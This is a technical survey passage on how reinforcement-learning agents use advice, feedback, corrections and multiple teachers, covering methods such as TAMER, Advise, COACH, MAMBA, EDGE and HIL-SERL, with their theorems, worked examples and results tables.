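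The guarantee applies only in the limit. Suppose our agent already knows the true values at B, 4 for finishing and 3.24 for going back, and its Φ for going back is still −4.74. It will go back as long as ξ is above 0.16. With C = 50 this lasts for 42 episodes, and because ξ falls only between episodes, something has to cut each of them short. On the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues set C to 5 for the bad teacher and 50 for the good one because those values worked best. A user who doesn't know how good the advice is can't choose C this way. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same criticism, that a fixed schedule can waste samples on bad advice and drop good advice too early.

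### Suggested actions and Q-learning

PIES and a teacher who suggests actions both influence what the agent does without changing what it is trying to maximise. The Q-learning update doesn't depend on who chose the action, so the robot learns the value of turning left just as well when the teacher suggests the turn as when it chooses the turn itself.

Under suggested actions, the Q-values in a finite MDP with γ < 1 and bounded rewards therefore still converge to the optimal ones, with probability 1, on the usual two conditions:

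- The agent takes every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each pair of a state and an action, the learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.

A learning rate of 1/n on the n-th visit meets the second condition. The rates have an infinite sum, so the agent can correct any initial error, and their squares have a finite sum, so random variation averages out. A constant rate of 0.1 fails because the estimates would keep moving with every lucky or unlucky reward.

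The teacher can break the first condition. If the teacher always says "left" and the robot always obeys, the robot's estimate for turning right never changes. If the robot obeys on 90% of visits and picks an action at random on the rest, it will eventually learn that turning right is better. A teacher with a fixed number of messages, like the one Torrey and Taylor studied, can't change what the student's estimates converge to if the student keeps exploring after the messages run out. But in a world with traps and no resets, no learner can meet the condition, because the robot can go down the staircase only once.

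Correct Q-values guarantee good behaviour only if the robot eventually stops exploring and following advice. The theorem applies to a table of values, not to a neural network that approximates one.

The pole and grid experiments used Sarsa, a variant of Q-learning that updates towards the value of the action the agent takes next instead of the best one. Its estimates therefore depend on the agent's current behaviour, including any influence from the teacher. Sarsa reaches the optimal policy only if advice and exploration both fade, and slowly enough that the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often.

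### Praise as a judgement

Loops arise because the agent adds up future praise. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, avoid them with a framework called TAMER. The agent fits a model of the trainer's feedback, H(s, a), treating each press as an example of how much the trainer likes that action in that state. It then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback, without looking further ahead. In the A–B task, if the trainer praises finishing and criticises going back, the agent finishes, however much praise it has received for stepping from A to B. The idea is that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects, so the agent doesn't have to.

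People press the button roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the action they are responding to. When the agent acts faster than that, TAMER divides each press among the recent actions according to how likely it is that the person was responding to each one. An early version of TAMER learned a decent policy for Tetris within three games.

The TAMER agent doesn't use the task's reward, so its policy isn't guaranteed to be optimal for the task. At best it learns to do what the trainer likes. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* and a follow-up, Knox and Stone looked for ways to combine the trainer's feedback with the task's reward. Of the eight combinations they tried, the two that consistently did best use the feedback to influence the choice of action and leave the reward unchanged.

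### Praise as evidence

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, go further and don't convert the feedback into a number of points at all. Their algorithm, Advise, treats "right" and "wrong" as evidence about which action is best. Let C be the probability that a label is correct, and let Δ be the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is optimal, judged by its own labels alone, is

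C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

If the teacher is correct 80% of the time (C = 0.8), three "right" labels and one "wrong" label for an action give Δ = 2 and a 94% probability that the action is optimal. If the teacher is correct only 55% of the time, the same labels give 60%. The full method assumes that each state has exactly one optimal action, so labels for the other actions also affect this probability.

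The agent also learns from the task's reward, using a form of Q-learning that tracks uncertainty to estimate how likely each action is to be the best. It multiplies these probabilities by the ones from the labels and rescales the products to sum to 1. Suppose that, of two actions, the first has a 30% chance of being the best according to experience and a 94% chance according to the labels. The products are 0.28 for the first action and 0.04 for the second, so the agent takes the first 87% of the time. As experience accumulates, the probabilities based on it become more extreme and can outweigh a few labels.

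Griffith and colleagues tested this with a simulated teacher on small versions of Pac-Man (a 5 × 5 grid with one ghost) and Frogger (a 4 × 4 grid with two cars). They averaged the results over 500 runs of 300 episodes each. The table compares Advise with an agent that adds the feedback to its reward. A score of 0 means the agent earned no more than it would have without a teacher, and 1 is the maximum possible.

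| Teacher's labels | Advise: Pac-Man, Frogger | Added to reward: Pac-Man, Frogger |
|---|---|---|
| After every action, always correct | 0.77, 0.45 | 0.54, 0.11 |
| After half of actions, 80% correct | 0.13, 0.22 | 0.17, 0.05 |
| After a tenth of actions, always correct | 0.21, 0.16 | 0.14, 0.03 |
| After every action, 55% correct | −0.01, 0.02 | −0.47, 0.00 |

The comparison somewhat favours Advise, which used the true value of C, while the reward-based agent kept the settings that had worked best with a perfect teacher. But the reward-based agent also got stuck in the loops that the theory predicts. In Frogger it could circle endlessly if each label was worth more than 1 point, although reaching the goal was worth 500. In Pac-Man it moved back and forth between two squares until the ghost came near.

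Griffith and colleagues state that the labels will eventually identify the optimal policy with probability 1 if the teacher keeps giving them and C, the probability that a label is right, is not exactly 0.5. They don't prove this as a theorem, and the result depends on the agent having a reasonable estimate of C. An agent that assumes its teacher is right 80% of the time, when the true figure is 45%, would become more and more certain of the wrong action. The agent also has to keep visiting every state, because it gets labels only for the actions it takes.

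### Feedback that depends on what the agent usually does

TAMER and Advise assume that a trainer's opinion of an action stays the same throughout training. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this by asking crowdworkers to train a virtual dog to walk to a target without crossing a forbidden area. The dog's moves were fixed in advance. In the first two episodes it crossed the area, took a safe detour or took the shortest safe route, depending on the group. In the third episode every dog took the detour. On average, trainers praised the first step of the detour if the dog had previously crossed the forbidden area, scoring it 9.8 on a scale from −50 to 50. They criticized the same step if the dog had already been taking the detour (−18.3) or the shortest safe route (−10.8).

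A quantity called the advantage behaves in a similar way. It is the value of taking an action once and then following the current policy, minus the value of following the current policy throughout. At the junction, the advantage of turning left depends on the robot's habit:

| The robot's habit | Value of the habit | Value of turning left once | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the stairs | 0 | 1 | +1 |
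| Turns left | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Turns right | 14.2 | 13.8 | −0.4 |

A trainer who gives feedback this way would praise the robot for turning left instead of falling, stop praising it once it turns left regularly, and object to left turns after it has learned something better.

MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm for such feedback, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). The agent's policy π has adjustable parameters θ. After taking action a in state s and receiving feedback f, the agent changes them by

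α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

Here ∇π(s, a) is the direction to move the parameters to make the action more likely, and α is the learning rate. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, and negative feedback makes it less likely. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for the agent getting more feedback on the actions it takes often.

If the feedback equals the advantage on average, this is a standard policy-gradient method, which converges to a local optimum of expected discounted reward. At a local optimum, no small change to the parameters improves the policy, but a very different policy might be much better. The theorem still holds if the trainer is stricter or more generous in some states than in others, as long as the shift is the same for every action in a state.

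The crowdworkers' feedback doesn't quite meet the simplest form of this condition. When a dog repeats its usual detour, the advantage is zero, but the crowdworkers gave it −18.3. This could reflect a general shift towards strictness, which the theorem permits, but a study that measured feedback on a single step can't determine whether it does. A trainer would also need to know the agent's policy to calculate the advantage, and in practice can only guess the policy from what the agent does.

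One of the researchers used a game controller to train a wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned the three simplest and failed at the two that combined several steps. A reward could also make the TAMER-trained robot abandon a correct behaviour. The trainer used many quick rewards to teach it to stay still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the trainer rewarded this once, it drove off. TAMER had learned to predict the stronger feedback of many presses, so a single press lowered the predicted feedback for staying below that for driving. Under COACH, any positive feedback makes an action more likely. These were demonstrations by an expert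 trainer, not a controlled comparison. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to agents that learn in Minecraft directly from screen pixels.

### Practice and critique

People who give feedback while the agent is acting have to keep up with it. In *Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice* by Judah, Roy and colleagues (2010), the teacher instead scrolls back and forth through a recording of an episode and marks any of the available actions as good or bad, including ones the agent didn't take. As in Walsh and colleagues' protocol, the teacher gives advice after seeing the agent perform, but here the teacher doesn't have to carry out the task. The agent then practises alone before the next critique.

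After each practice session, the agent looks for the policy parameters θ that maximise

λU(θ) − (1 − λ)L(θ).

U estimates the reward the policy would earn, using all the recorded practice episodes. An episode counts for more if the new policy would be more likely to produce it than the policy that did. L measures disagreement with the critiques. For each marked state, it adds

−log(1 + probability of a good action − probability of a bad action).

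This is lowest when the agent always picks one of the good actions, no matter which. A state with three good actions therefore causes no conflict, whereas Advise assumes that only one of them can be right.

The weight λ sets how much the critiques count. Judah and colleagues found that no fixed schedule for it suited all users, so the agent tries 11 values from 0 to 1, runs each resulting policy, and keeps the one that earns the most reward. At λ = 1 the critiques have no effect, so the agent can discard bad advice if practice shows that it doesn't help. This safeguard is sensible but has no convergence theorem. The search for θ can stop at a local optimum, and a few test runs may pick the wrong λ.

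Judah and colleagues tested the agent in a strategy game, in battles between two groups of five soldiers on two maps. The score is the number of hit points the winning side has left, with a minus sign if the agent loses. After 500 practice episodes without a teacher, the agent scored −7.4 on one map and 12.1 on the other. The researchers then replayed the critiques of four users to the agent and let it practise for 100 episodes. It won in all four cases, with scores between 88 and 161. The agent scored highest with the critiques of a user who had given only 33 labels, and practice raised that score only from 160 to 161. With another user's 115 labels on the same map, the agent scored −96 before practice and 93 after it.

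When ten users taught the agent live, practice no longer helped. Nine of them reached a score of 50 in the half hour they had with a version that learned only from critiques, but only six did in the hour they had with the full system. Users had to wait 3 to 7 minutes during each practice session, and most gave the full system only about half as many labels as the critique-only version. Some also found that the agent played badly after practice, as if it had ignored them. Judah and colleagues suspect that the practice sessions were too short to make up for the missing advice, and suggest letting users leave and check in from time to time.

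## What happens when the teacher is wrong?

Judah and colleagues' agent also received the task's rewards, so it could discard a user's critiques if it found while practicing that they didn't help. An agent that learns only from a teacher's answers can't check them this way. How much the teacher's mistakes harm its learning depends on what kind of mistakes they are.

### Four kinds of error

Some errors are random slips, like those of Sekhari and colleagues' noisy teacher. An agent can filter out most of them by asking the same question several times and following the majority answer. Asking again doesn't help if the teacher is consistently suboptimal, like the one at the junction who always turns left.

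A biased teacher errs in the same direction everywhere. Suppose a driving instructor always steers two degrees too far to the left. Averaging a thousand of the instructor's answers gives a very precise estimate, but the estimate is still two degrees too far to the left. The answers are still useful, though, because an agent that discovered the bias could correct each one by the same amount.

A teacher can also mislead the agent without making a mistake, by acting on information the agent doesn't have. Suppose a robot can open a red, a blue or a green door. Each day either the red or the blue door hides a parcel, which gives a reward of 3, and the other sets off an alarm, which gives a reward of -3. The green door always gives a reward of 1. The teacher sees on a monitor where the parcel is and gets 3 every day. A robot that copies the teacher without seeing the monitor learns to open the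 red and blue doors equally often, and gets 0 on average. It would do better with the green door, which the teacher never opens. The teacher can also lack information that the agent has. For example, a teacher who can't see that a corridor is blocked will keep recommending it.

An agent can detect all of these errors from its rewards, but only if it sometimes tries actions the teacher doesn't recommend. Walsh and colleagues' agent came to outperform its poor teacher in the blocks task because it saw how often each action worked. Such experiments are dangerous near a trap, so Kosoy allows the advisor to be mediocre but requires that it never enter a trap.

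### Choosing one adviser

An agent with several teachers can use the rewards to compare them. Azar, Lazaric and Brunskill (2013), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Policy Advice*, give the agent m fixed policies and let it choose which one to follow. Their algorithm, RLPA, works as follows:

1. For each policy, the agent takes the average reward so far and adds a margin for uncertainty, which shrinks the longer it has run the policy.
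2. It runs the policy with the highest total, at most until it has doubled the number of steps it has spent on that policy.
3. If the rewards fall too far below the earlier average for chance to explain, it drops the policy.
4. When the trial ends, it restores all the policies and starts a new trial twice as long.

The agent restores the policies because it may have dropped the best one by mistake. The right margin depends on how much a policy's total reward can vary with its starting state. The agent doesn't know this amount, so it starts with a low guess and raises the guess from trial to trial.

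Regret against the best of the m policies grows as √(mT) over T steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. It doesn't depend on the number of states, because the agent only compares the m policies' average rewards and never models the environment. However, the constants are large. With four policies, rewards between 0 and 1 and 95% confidence, the bound guarantees an average loss below 0.1 per step only after about 10 billion steps.

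Azar and colleagues tested RLPA on grids of different sizes, with four policies that included the optimal one. Over 100,000 steps, RLPA's average loss was about the same on every grid, while the loss of a standard algorithm without advice grew with the size of the grid. Another agent, which received four complete models of the environment instead of four policies, did better than RLPA on small grids but not on larger ones.

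RLPA can tolerate any number of bad advisers if one is good, but it can't correct bad advice. If every adviser at the junction turns left, the agent gets a reward of 1 per step instead of the 1.5 it would get by turning right. After a million steps, its regret against the optimum is 500,000. The theorem also requires that the best policy settle into the same routine wherever it starts. The staircase violates this condition, and an agent that tests every adviser will go down the stairs if any adviser does.

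The margin for uncertainty matters because past reward alone can be misleading. *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (2025) has a student consult the teacher with the highest total reward so far, and reports that agents prefer low-reward teachers. This could happen, for example, if the student consults the left-turning teacher first. That teacher then has a total of 1 and the other has 0, so the student never consults the better one.

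### When advice does more harm than good

*Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings* (Zhan, Bou Ammar and Taylor, 2016) describes a student that asks all its teachers for advice in each new state and stores the most popular action. If 11 teachers choose between two actions and each is independently right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time. Voting therefore works well against random mistakes, but the student still stores the wrong action when most of the teachers make the same mistake.

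The student also learns for itself, and relies less on the teachers as it gains experience. Zhan and colleagues bound its regret by the bound for learning alone multiplied by

1 − β + ρβ,

where β measures how much the student relies on advice, and ρ is the teachers' regret divided by the regret of learning alone. With β = 0.5, perfect teachers (ρ = 0) halve the bound, and teachers with ρ = 3 double it. Zhan and colleagues call the advice "negative transfer" if ρ is above 1.

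The same teacher can help at first and do harm later. Suppose a teacher at the junction (without the staircase, since the theorem doesn't allow traps) always turns left and so loses 0.5 per step, while a student learning alone would have a regret of 10√T after T steps. After 100 steps the teacher has lost 50 and the student 100, so ρ = 0.5. After 10,000 steps the teacher has lost 5,000 and the student 1,000, so ρ = 5. This is a good reason to phase out advice even from a fairly good teacher.

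The theorem's bound barely reflects such temporary help, because β is the smallest weight the student gives the teachers in any round. In the experiments this weight halved in each of ten rounds, down to about 0.001, so the bound for perfect teachers is only 0.1% lower than for no teachers. The actual benefit was much larger. On a combination lock, a grid and a block-moving puzzle, students with optimal teachers performed about as well as the optimal policy from the start. With teachers who gave random or deliberately terrible advice, the students still learned to act optimally, but more slowly than without advice. RLPA didn't improve at all when its teachers were very poor.

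### A different teacher for each situation

An agent that picks one teacher for the whole task makes no use of what the others know. Suppose a delivery takes two actions, picking up a parcel and handing it over. Anna succeeds at 90% of pickups and 50% of handovers, while Ben succeeds at 52% of pickups and 90% of handovers. Alone, Anna completes 45% of deliveries and Ben completes 46.8%. An agent that followed Anna for the pickup and Ben for the handover would complete 81%.

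Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, study how an agent can find such combinations. A natural rule is to follow whichever teacher's policy has the highest value from the current state. They prove that this rule does at least as well as following any single teacher, but here it does no better than following Ben. His policy has the higher value both at the start and after the pickup, so the agent never follows Anna.

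Under Cheng and colleagues' own benchmark, the agent looks one step ahead and takes the action that leads to the best result if the best teacher for the next state then takes over. Anna's pickup followed by Ben's handover scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, against 0.52 × 0.9 = 0.468 for Ben's pickup, so the agent chooses Anna's. This rule is also at least as good as every teacher, although they give an example in which the simpler rule does better.

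In practice the agent has to learn how good each teacher is. In the MAMBA algorithm, the agent starts an episode itself and hands control to a randomly chosen teacher at a random moment. It uses the rewards that follow to estimate how well that teacher can do from that point. The agent then runs an episode alone and makes its actions more likely if they did better than the best teacher's estimated value. It doesn't need to see the teachers' actions, only the rewards.

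The best policy that MAMBA finds in N rounds has an expected value of at least

V + Δ − ε − C(b + √(ν/N)).

V is the value of the best teacher for each starting state, averaged over starting states, and Δ, which is never negative, is the gain from looking one step ahead. ε is the loss if the agent's network can't represent the benchmark policy, C is a constant, and b and ν are the bias and variance of the agent's learning signal. More training reduces the variance term but not b, so the agent may do worse than its teachers if its estimates of their values stay wrong.

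A setting λ controls how far the agent looks ahead on its own. At λ = 0, the agent looks one step ahead and then assumes a teacher takes over. At λ = 1, it ignores the teachers and learns from the task's rewards alone. Looking further ahead allows larger improvements but makes learning noisier.

MAMBA can handle a teacher's slips, bias and poor judgement, because all of them lower the rewards after a handover. A teacher with private information is a harder case, which the theorem doesn't cover. The teacher with the monitor earns 3 at the three doors, so an agent with λ = 0 would go there instead of taking a guaranteed 2 elsewhere. Without the monitor, the agent could earn no more than 1 there on average.

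Cheng and colleagues tested MAMBA on four simulated control tasks with up to eight half-trained teachers. On the pole-balancing task, the teachers' scores ranged from 9 to 87. With λ = 0.9, MAMBA learned faster than both ordinary reinforcement learning and a method that imitated only the best teacher. Adding weaker teachers to the best one often helped further. The benefit was smaller on the more complex tasks, where the agent had to divide a fixed number of episodes among more teachers.

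### When every teacher is poor

If every teacher is bad in a given state, even the best of them is a bad guide there. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (Liu, Yoneda and colleagues, 2023) solves this by adding the agent itself to the list of teachers. Its method, RPI, decides who should finish an episode by comparing an optimistic estimate of each teacher's value with a pessimistic estimate of the agent's. If the estimates are 10 ± 3 for a teacher and 12 ± 1 for the agent, the teacher takes over, because 13 is more than 11. The agent keeps consulting teachers until it is fairly sure that it can do better. But when it updates its policy, it ignores any teacher whose value is too uncertain.

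On eight simulated tasks with three teachers each, RPI did better than MAMBA, ordinary reinforcement learning and three other methods. On one task, it scored 645 with all three teachers and less than 600 with any single teacher.

These methods aim to outperform the teachers, and there is a theoretical reason not to aim for an optimal policy. In *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles*, Hussing, Kearns and colleagues (2024) assume only that the agent can fit each teacher's value function accurately in the states it reaches. They prove that the agent can then efficiently learn to follow, in each state, a teacher whose value there is nearly the highest. They also cite a proof that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, learning an optimal policy can be computationally intractable even with a more general fitting tool.

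### Advice that is too pessimistic

A teacher may predict the value of each action instead of recommending one. Golowich and Moitra (2021) show in *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?* that whether these predictions are too high or too low then matters more than how far off they are.

At the junction, the true values are 14.2 for turning right, 13.8 for turning left and 0 for the stairs. Suppose the teacher predicts 14.2, 20 and 5. The prediction for the stairs is far too high, but it is still below 14.2, so the agent has no reason to try them. Only the prediction for turning left can mislead the agent, and the agent will correct it after enough left turns. Golowich and Moitra prove that if the teacher never undervalues the best action, regret depends on the number of such misleading predictions instead of the total number of states and actions.

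Now suppose the teacher predicts 10 for turning right and 13.8 for turning left. The agent turns left, finds that the prediction was accurate, and never learns that turning right is better. To guard against this, their algorithm explores for a while without trusting the predictions. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 (unrelated to MAMBA's) sets how long. Ignoring logarithms and powers of the episode length, regret is of order

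√(SAT/λ)

for any advice, however bad, and

√(λSAT) + √(FT)

if the teacher never undervalues the best action. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and F is the number of misleading predictions. Reducing λ from 1 to 0.01 makes the bound for arbitrary advice ten times worse and the √(λSAT) term ten times smaller. No setting is best for both, so a designer has to decide how far to trust the teacher before seeing any results.

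### Five methods compared

Researchers have usually tested each method on their own tasks with their own teachers. Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026), in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, compared five methods under the same conditions. All five build on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm in which an "actor" network chooses actions and "critic" networks estimate their value. The agent sees the task's rewards and can query one expert, a hand-designed controller, in any state. The methods use the expert in different ways:

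- IBRL takes the expert's action or the agent's own, whichever the critics rate higher.
- JSRL-curriculum lets the expert start each episode and hands over to the agent earlier and earlier as training goes on.
- JSRL-training-time lets the expert act for the first part of training, then leaves everything to the agent.
- Residual SAC always uses the expert's action but adds a limited correction.
- EDGE, their own method, chooses at random between the two actions and favours the one with the better pessimistic estimate.

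They trained each method for a million steps on four simulated tasks: flying an aircraft in a circle, controlling the water levels in connected tanks, heating a glass furnace, and making a cheetah-like robot run. Only the aircraft task can end early, if the aircraft crashes. The table gives typical scores from 100 training runs (50 for the cheetah).

| Method | Aircraft | Tanks | Furnace | Cheetah |
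|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 4,766 | 246 | 4,315 | 291 |
| SAC without expert | −6,099 | 243 | 5,406 | 667 |
| IBRL | 9,536 | 239 | 5,413 | 814 |
| JSRL-curriculum | 9,291 | 239 | 5,405 | 818 |
| JSRL-training-time | 9,651 | 237 | 5,409 | 774 |
| Residual SAC | 3,211 | 250 | 5,424 | 739 |
| EDGE | 9,409 | 243 | 5,416 | 751 |
| Highest possible | 10,000 | 500 | 5,760 | 1,000 |

Berthelot and colleagues compare results across tasks using an expert-normalized advantage, the agent's gain over the expert divided by the largest possible gain. It is 0 for an agent that matches the expert and 1 for a perfect score. On the aircraft task, JSRL-training-time scores 0.93 and Residual SAC scores −0.30.

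The expert made the most difference on the aircraft task, where four of the methods far outperformed both the expert and an agent without one. The expert hardly mattered on the furnace, where no method beat plain SAC by even 1%. The paper recommends using the expert unchanged on both the tanks and the furnace, but in its results for the furnace, every trained agent did much better than the expert.

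### Three ways to fail

Berthelot and colleagues attribute the differences to three failure modes, the first of which they call a critic blind spot. When IBRL's critics rate the expert's action above the agent's own, the agent takes the expert's action, so the critics get no new data about the agent's. But the actor still learns from the critics' estimates of those untried actions. This should do the most harm when the expert is hard to beat, and IBRL did score slightly below plain SAC on the tanks. The blind spot is probably not the whole explanation, because both JSRL methods, which don't choose actions this way, scored at least as low.

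Residual SAC fails when the expert's mistakes are larger than the correction it is allowed to add. On the aircraft task, it ended up performing worse than the expert for this reason. The limit on corrections helps when the expert is good. On the tank task, Residual SAC matched the expert from the first evaluation, while the other methods needed hundreds of thousands of steps.

JSRL-training-time depends on what the expert shows it at the start. With a good expert, it had the highest score on the aircraft task. When the researchers badly mistuned the expert's settings, JSRL-training-time's score fell to −6,590. EDGE, which can keep consulting the expert or overrule it, did better but still scored −4,745. On the cheetah task, JSRL-training-time also lost most of its score, and no other method had a comparable drop.

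### What EDGE changes

EDGE aims to remove the blind spot. It scores an action by taking the lowest estimate from several critics and subtracting κ times the gap between the highest and lowest estimates. Suppose two critics rate the expert's action at 9 and 10, and the agent's at 8 and 12. With κ = 0.5, the scores are 8.5 and 6. The agent's action scores lower despite its higher average because the critics disagree more about it. EDGE turns the difference in scores into a probability, here a 78% chance of taking the expert's action if the parameter that controls randomness is 2. The agent still tries its own action regularly, so the critics keep learning about it.

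In shorter runs on the aircraft task, an agent with neither random choice nor pessimistic scoring scored 2,293. Random choice alone raised this to 6,109, pessimistic scoring alone to 5,468, and both together to 6,230, so either change alone brings most of the benefit. The best settings varied greatly between tasks (κ ranged from 0.12 to 4.05), so a user would have to tune them.

In another test, the researchers hid the expert's internal memory from EDGE. Several of the expert controllers keep a running total of past errors, so they may act differently in two situations that look identical to the agent. Every method that used the expert in the main comparison had access to this total. Without it, EDGE's score on the aircraft task fell by about 70%.

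### Matching the method to the error

After training, the researchers also tested the agents with either a constant bias added to every expert action or random noise added to the agent's observations. On the aircraft task, only Residual SAC kept a positive score under these disturbances, although its score was low under normal conditions. The researchers did not test an expert that makes occasional random mistakes.

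From these results they derive a rule for choosing a method. They identified the failure modes after seeing the results on the same four tasks, so the rule is a set of predictions to test on new ones:

- If the expert scores at least 90% as well as an agent trained alone, and episodes can't end in failure, use Residual SAC and avoid IBRL.
- If the expert scores below about 60% on such a task, use IBRL or JSRL-curriculum and avoid Residual SAC.
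- If episodes can end in failure, use JSRL-curriculum or EDGE.
- If the expert may be badly tuned during training, use JSRL-curriculum or EDGE and avoid JSRL-training-time.
- If the expert's actions may be biased or the agent's observations noisy after training, use Residual SAC.

The last two recommendations conflict when an expert is badly tuned during training and biased afterwards, and none of the five methods did best under both conditions.

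## How well do asking and correcting work in practice?

The expert in Berthelot and colleagues' comparison was a program that could answer at each of a million steps. People get tired and react late, and every call to a stronger language model costs money. Researchers who use people or language models as teachers therefore need to report how much help the agent used as well as its final performance. It also matters whether the teacher was a person or a program, because in many studies of "human" feedback a program stands in for the human.

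### Treating an interruption as a mistake

In most recent robot experiments, a person watches the robot and takes over the controls when it does badly. HG-DAgger, a common variant of DAgger, trains the robot to copy what the person did during each takeover, so the robot can't become better than the person. In *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the robot instead learns by reinforcement to act in ways that don't lead to takeovers. It gets a reward of −1 for the action just before the person steps in, 0 for every other action, and nothing from the task itself.

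One example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car trained to copy the driver would brake hard at the last moment, whereas a car trained to avoid takeovers would drive differently in the seconds before. Learning to avoid takeovers relies on people noticing mistakes that they couldn't correct well themselves.

In simulation, the researchers could set the teacher's skill. The table gives some of their results on three tasks: turning a pen with a robot hand, walking, and hopping. A good reference policy scores 100.

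| Task | Teacher's own score | RLIF | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walking | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

These teachers were weak only in how they acted. A separate value function determined when they stepped in, and it could be much better than the policy that supplied their actions. If it rated the teacher's action above the agent's by more than a margin δ, the teacher stepped in with a high probability, such as 95%. The agent did worse when the researchers made the value function less accurate. When the weakest walking teacher stepped in at random instead, the agent scored only about as well as that teacher.

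A real person supplied the takeovers for two tasks with a robot arm. The arm learned from camera images to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. It succeeded every time after six rounds of practice, which took 20 minutes including resets and pauses. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding 95% of the time after seven rounds.

RLIF is the only robot system in this section with a theorem of its own. Let V* be the optimal value, V_A the value of the agent's final policy, V_T the value of the teacher's actions, and V_J the value of the policy by which the teacher judges. Then

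V* − V_A ≤ min(V* − V_J, V* − V_T) + δε/(1 − γ).

Here ε is how often the agent disagrees with the teacher's actions or with the judge's, whichever is more frequent. The theorem assumes that the agent has found the best possible policy for avoiding takeovers, and that the teacher steps in according to the rule used in the simulations. Luo and colleagues derive a bound for DAgger with V* − V_T in place of the minimum, and conclude that RLIF is at least as good.

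The junction shows why this conclusion doesn't quite follow. A teacher might know that turning right is best but always turn left when in control, and step in when the robot's action looks worse than a left turn by more than 0.5. The robot learns to avoid the stairs. But neither a left turn nor a right turn leads to a takeover, so the robot may turn left for ever and lose 4.2 compared with the optimum. Because the robot always matches the teacher's actions, ε is 0 in DAgger's bound, which gives 4.2. In RLIF's bound ε is 1, because the robot never does what the teacher judges best, and the bound gives 5.

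The reward can also mislead the robot if the person steps in inconsistently. A robot that stands still earns the highest possible reward unless the person treats standing still as a mistake. The theorem also assumes that the teacher's standard never changes, but MacGlashan and colleagues found that people judge the same action differently depending on what the agent usually does.

### Correcting a robot while it practises

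Two of the same researchers later combined takeovers with a reward for completing the task. In Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, the system is HIL-SERL, and a person trains it as follows:

1. The person steers the robot by hand to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A classifier learns to tell them apart, and from then on it supplies the reward.
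2. The person demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The robot practises, and the person takes over briefly when it gets stuck or is about to do something it can't recover from.
4. The robot learns from both its own attempts and the person's actions. Half of each batch of training data comes from the demonstrations and corrections.

The tasks included inserting memory cards, assembling a shelf and fitting a timing belt with two arms. The robot succeeded in all 100 test trials on every individual task, usually after 1 to 2.5 hours of training, though the timing belt took 6 hours. Robots trained by imitation succeeded in 49.7% of trials on average. For most tasks the imitation method was HG-DAgger, with the same number of episodes and a similar number of takeovers. The robot may still fail occasionally, since one that fails 3% of the time would pass all 100 trials in about 1 of every 20 such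 tests.

HIL-SERL was also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task against 9.6 for the robots trained by imitation. Discounting makes an early success worth more than a late one, so HIL-SERL's training rewards shortcuts. Imitation training doesn't reward speed, so the robot reproduces the person's pauses and detours.

The amount of human help is harder to compare because the paper reports the share of time the person was in control, not the number of takeovers. That share fell to zero by the end of training, whereas with HG-DAgger it didn't fall consistently.

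To measure how much the corrections contributed, the researchers trained robots with 200 demonstrations but no corrections. These robots inserted a memory card in 48% of trials and never assembled a car dashboard. They flipped an object in a pan every time, but that movement is too fast for corrections to be practical. Robots trained with neither demonstrations nor corrections failed at all three tasks.

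Luo and colleagues advise people correcting a robot not to take over for long stretches and finish the task, especially early in training. When a person does this, the learning rule passes credit for their success back to the bad situation the robot got into, so the robot overestimates how good that situation was.

### Learning faster from corrections

*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by training a separate value function on successful human runs and on failed runs that ended in states the person marked as beyond recovery. Training penalizes the robot's own value estimates for human-like actions only when they fall below the separate function's estimates. When the person takes over, the system also lowers its ratings of up to ten actions that came just before.

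The second component is a "fence" around the actions people have taken in similar states. The robot uses its own value estimates to choose among actions inside the fence, but the method pushes it back towards the human action if it goes outside. This lets the robot improve on its teacher without trying actions that nobody has experience of.

A real robot arm reached a 90% success rate on five tasks after 18 to 63 minutes of practice. The table gives success rates in 60 test episodes per task.

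| Task | ReF-HIL | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 100% | 86.7% | 16.7% |
| Unscrewing a bottle cap | 100% | 76.7% | 1.7% |
| Fitting a gear | 95.0% | 38.3% | 6.7% |
| Inserting a plug | 91.7% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Routing a two-branch cable | 95.0% | 5.0% | 0% |

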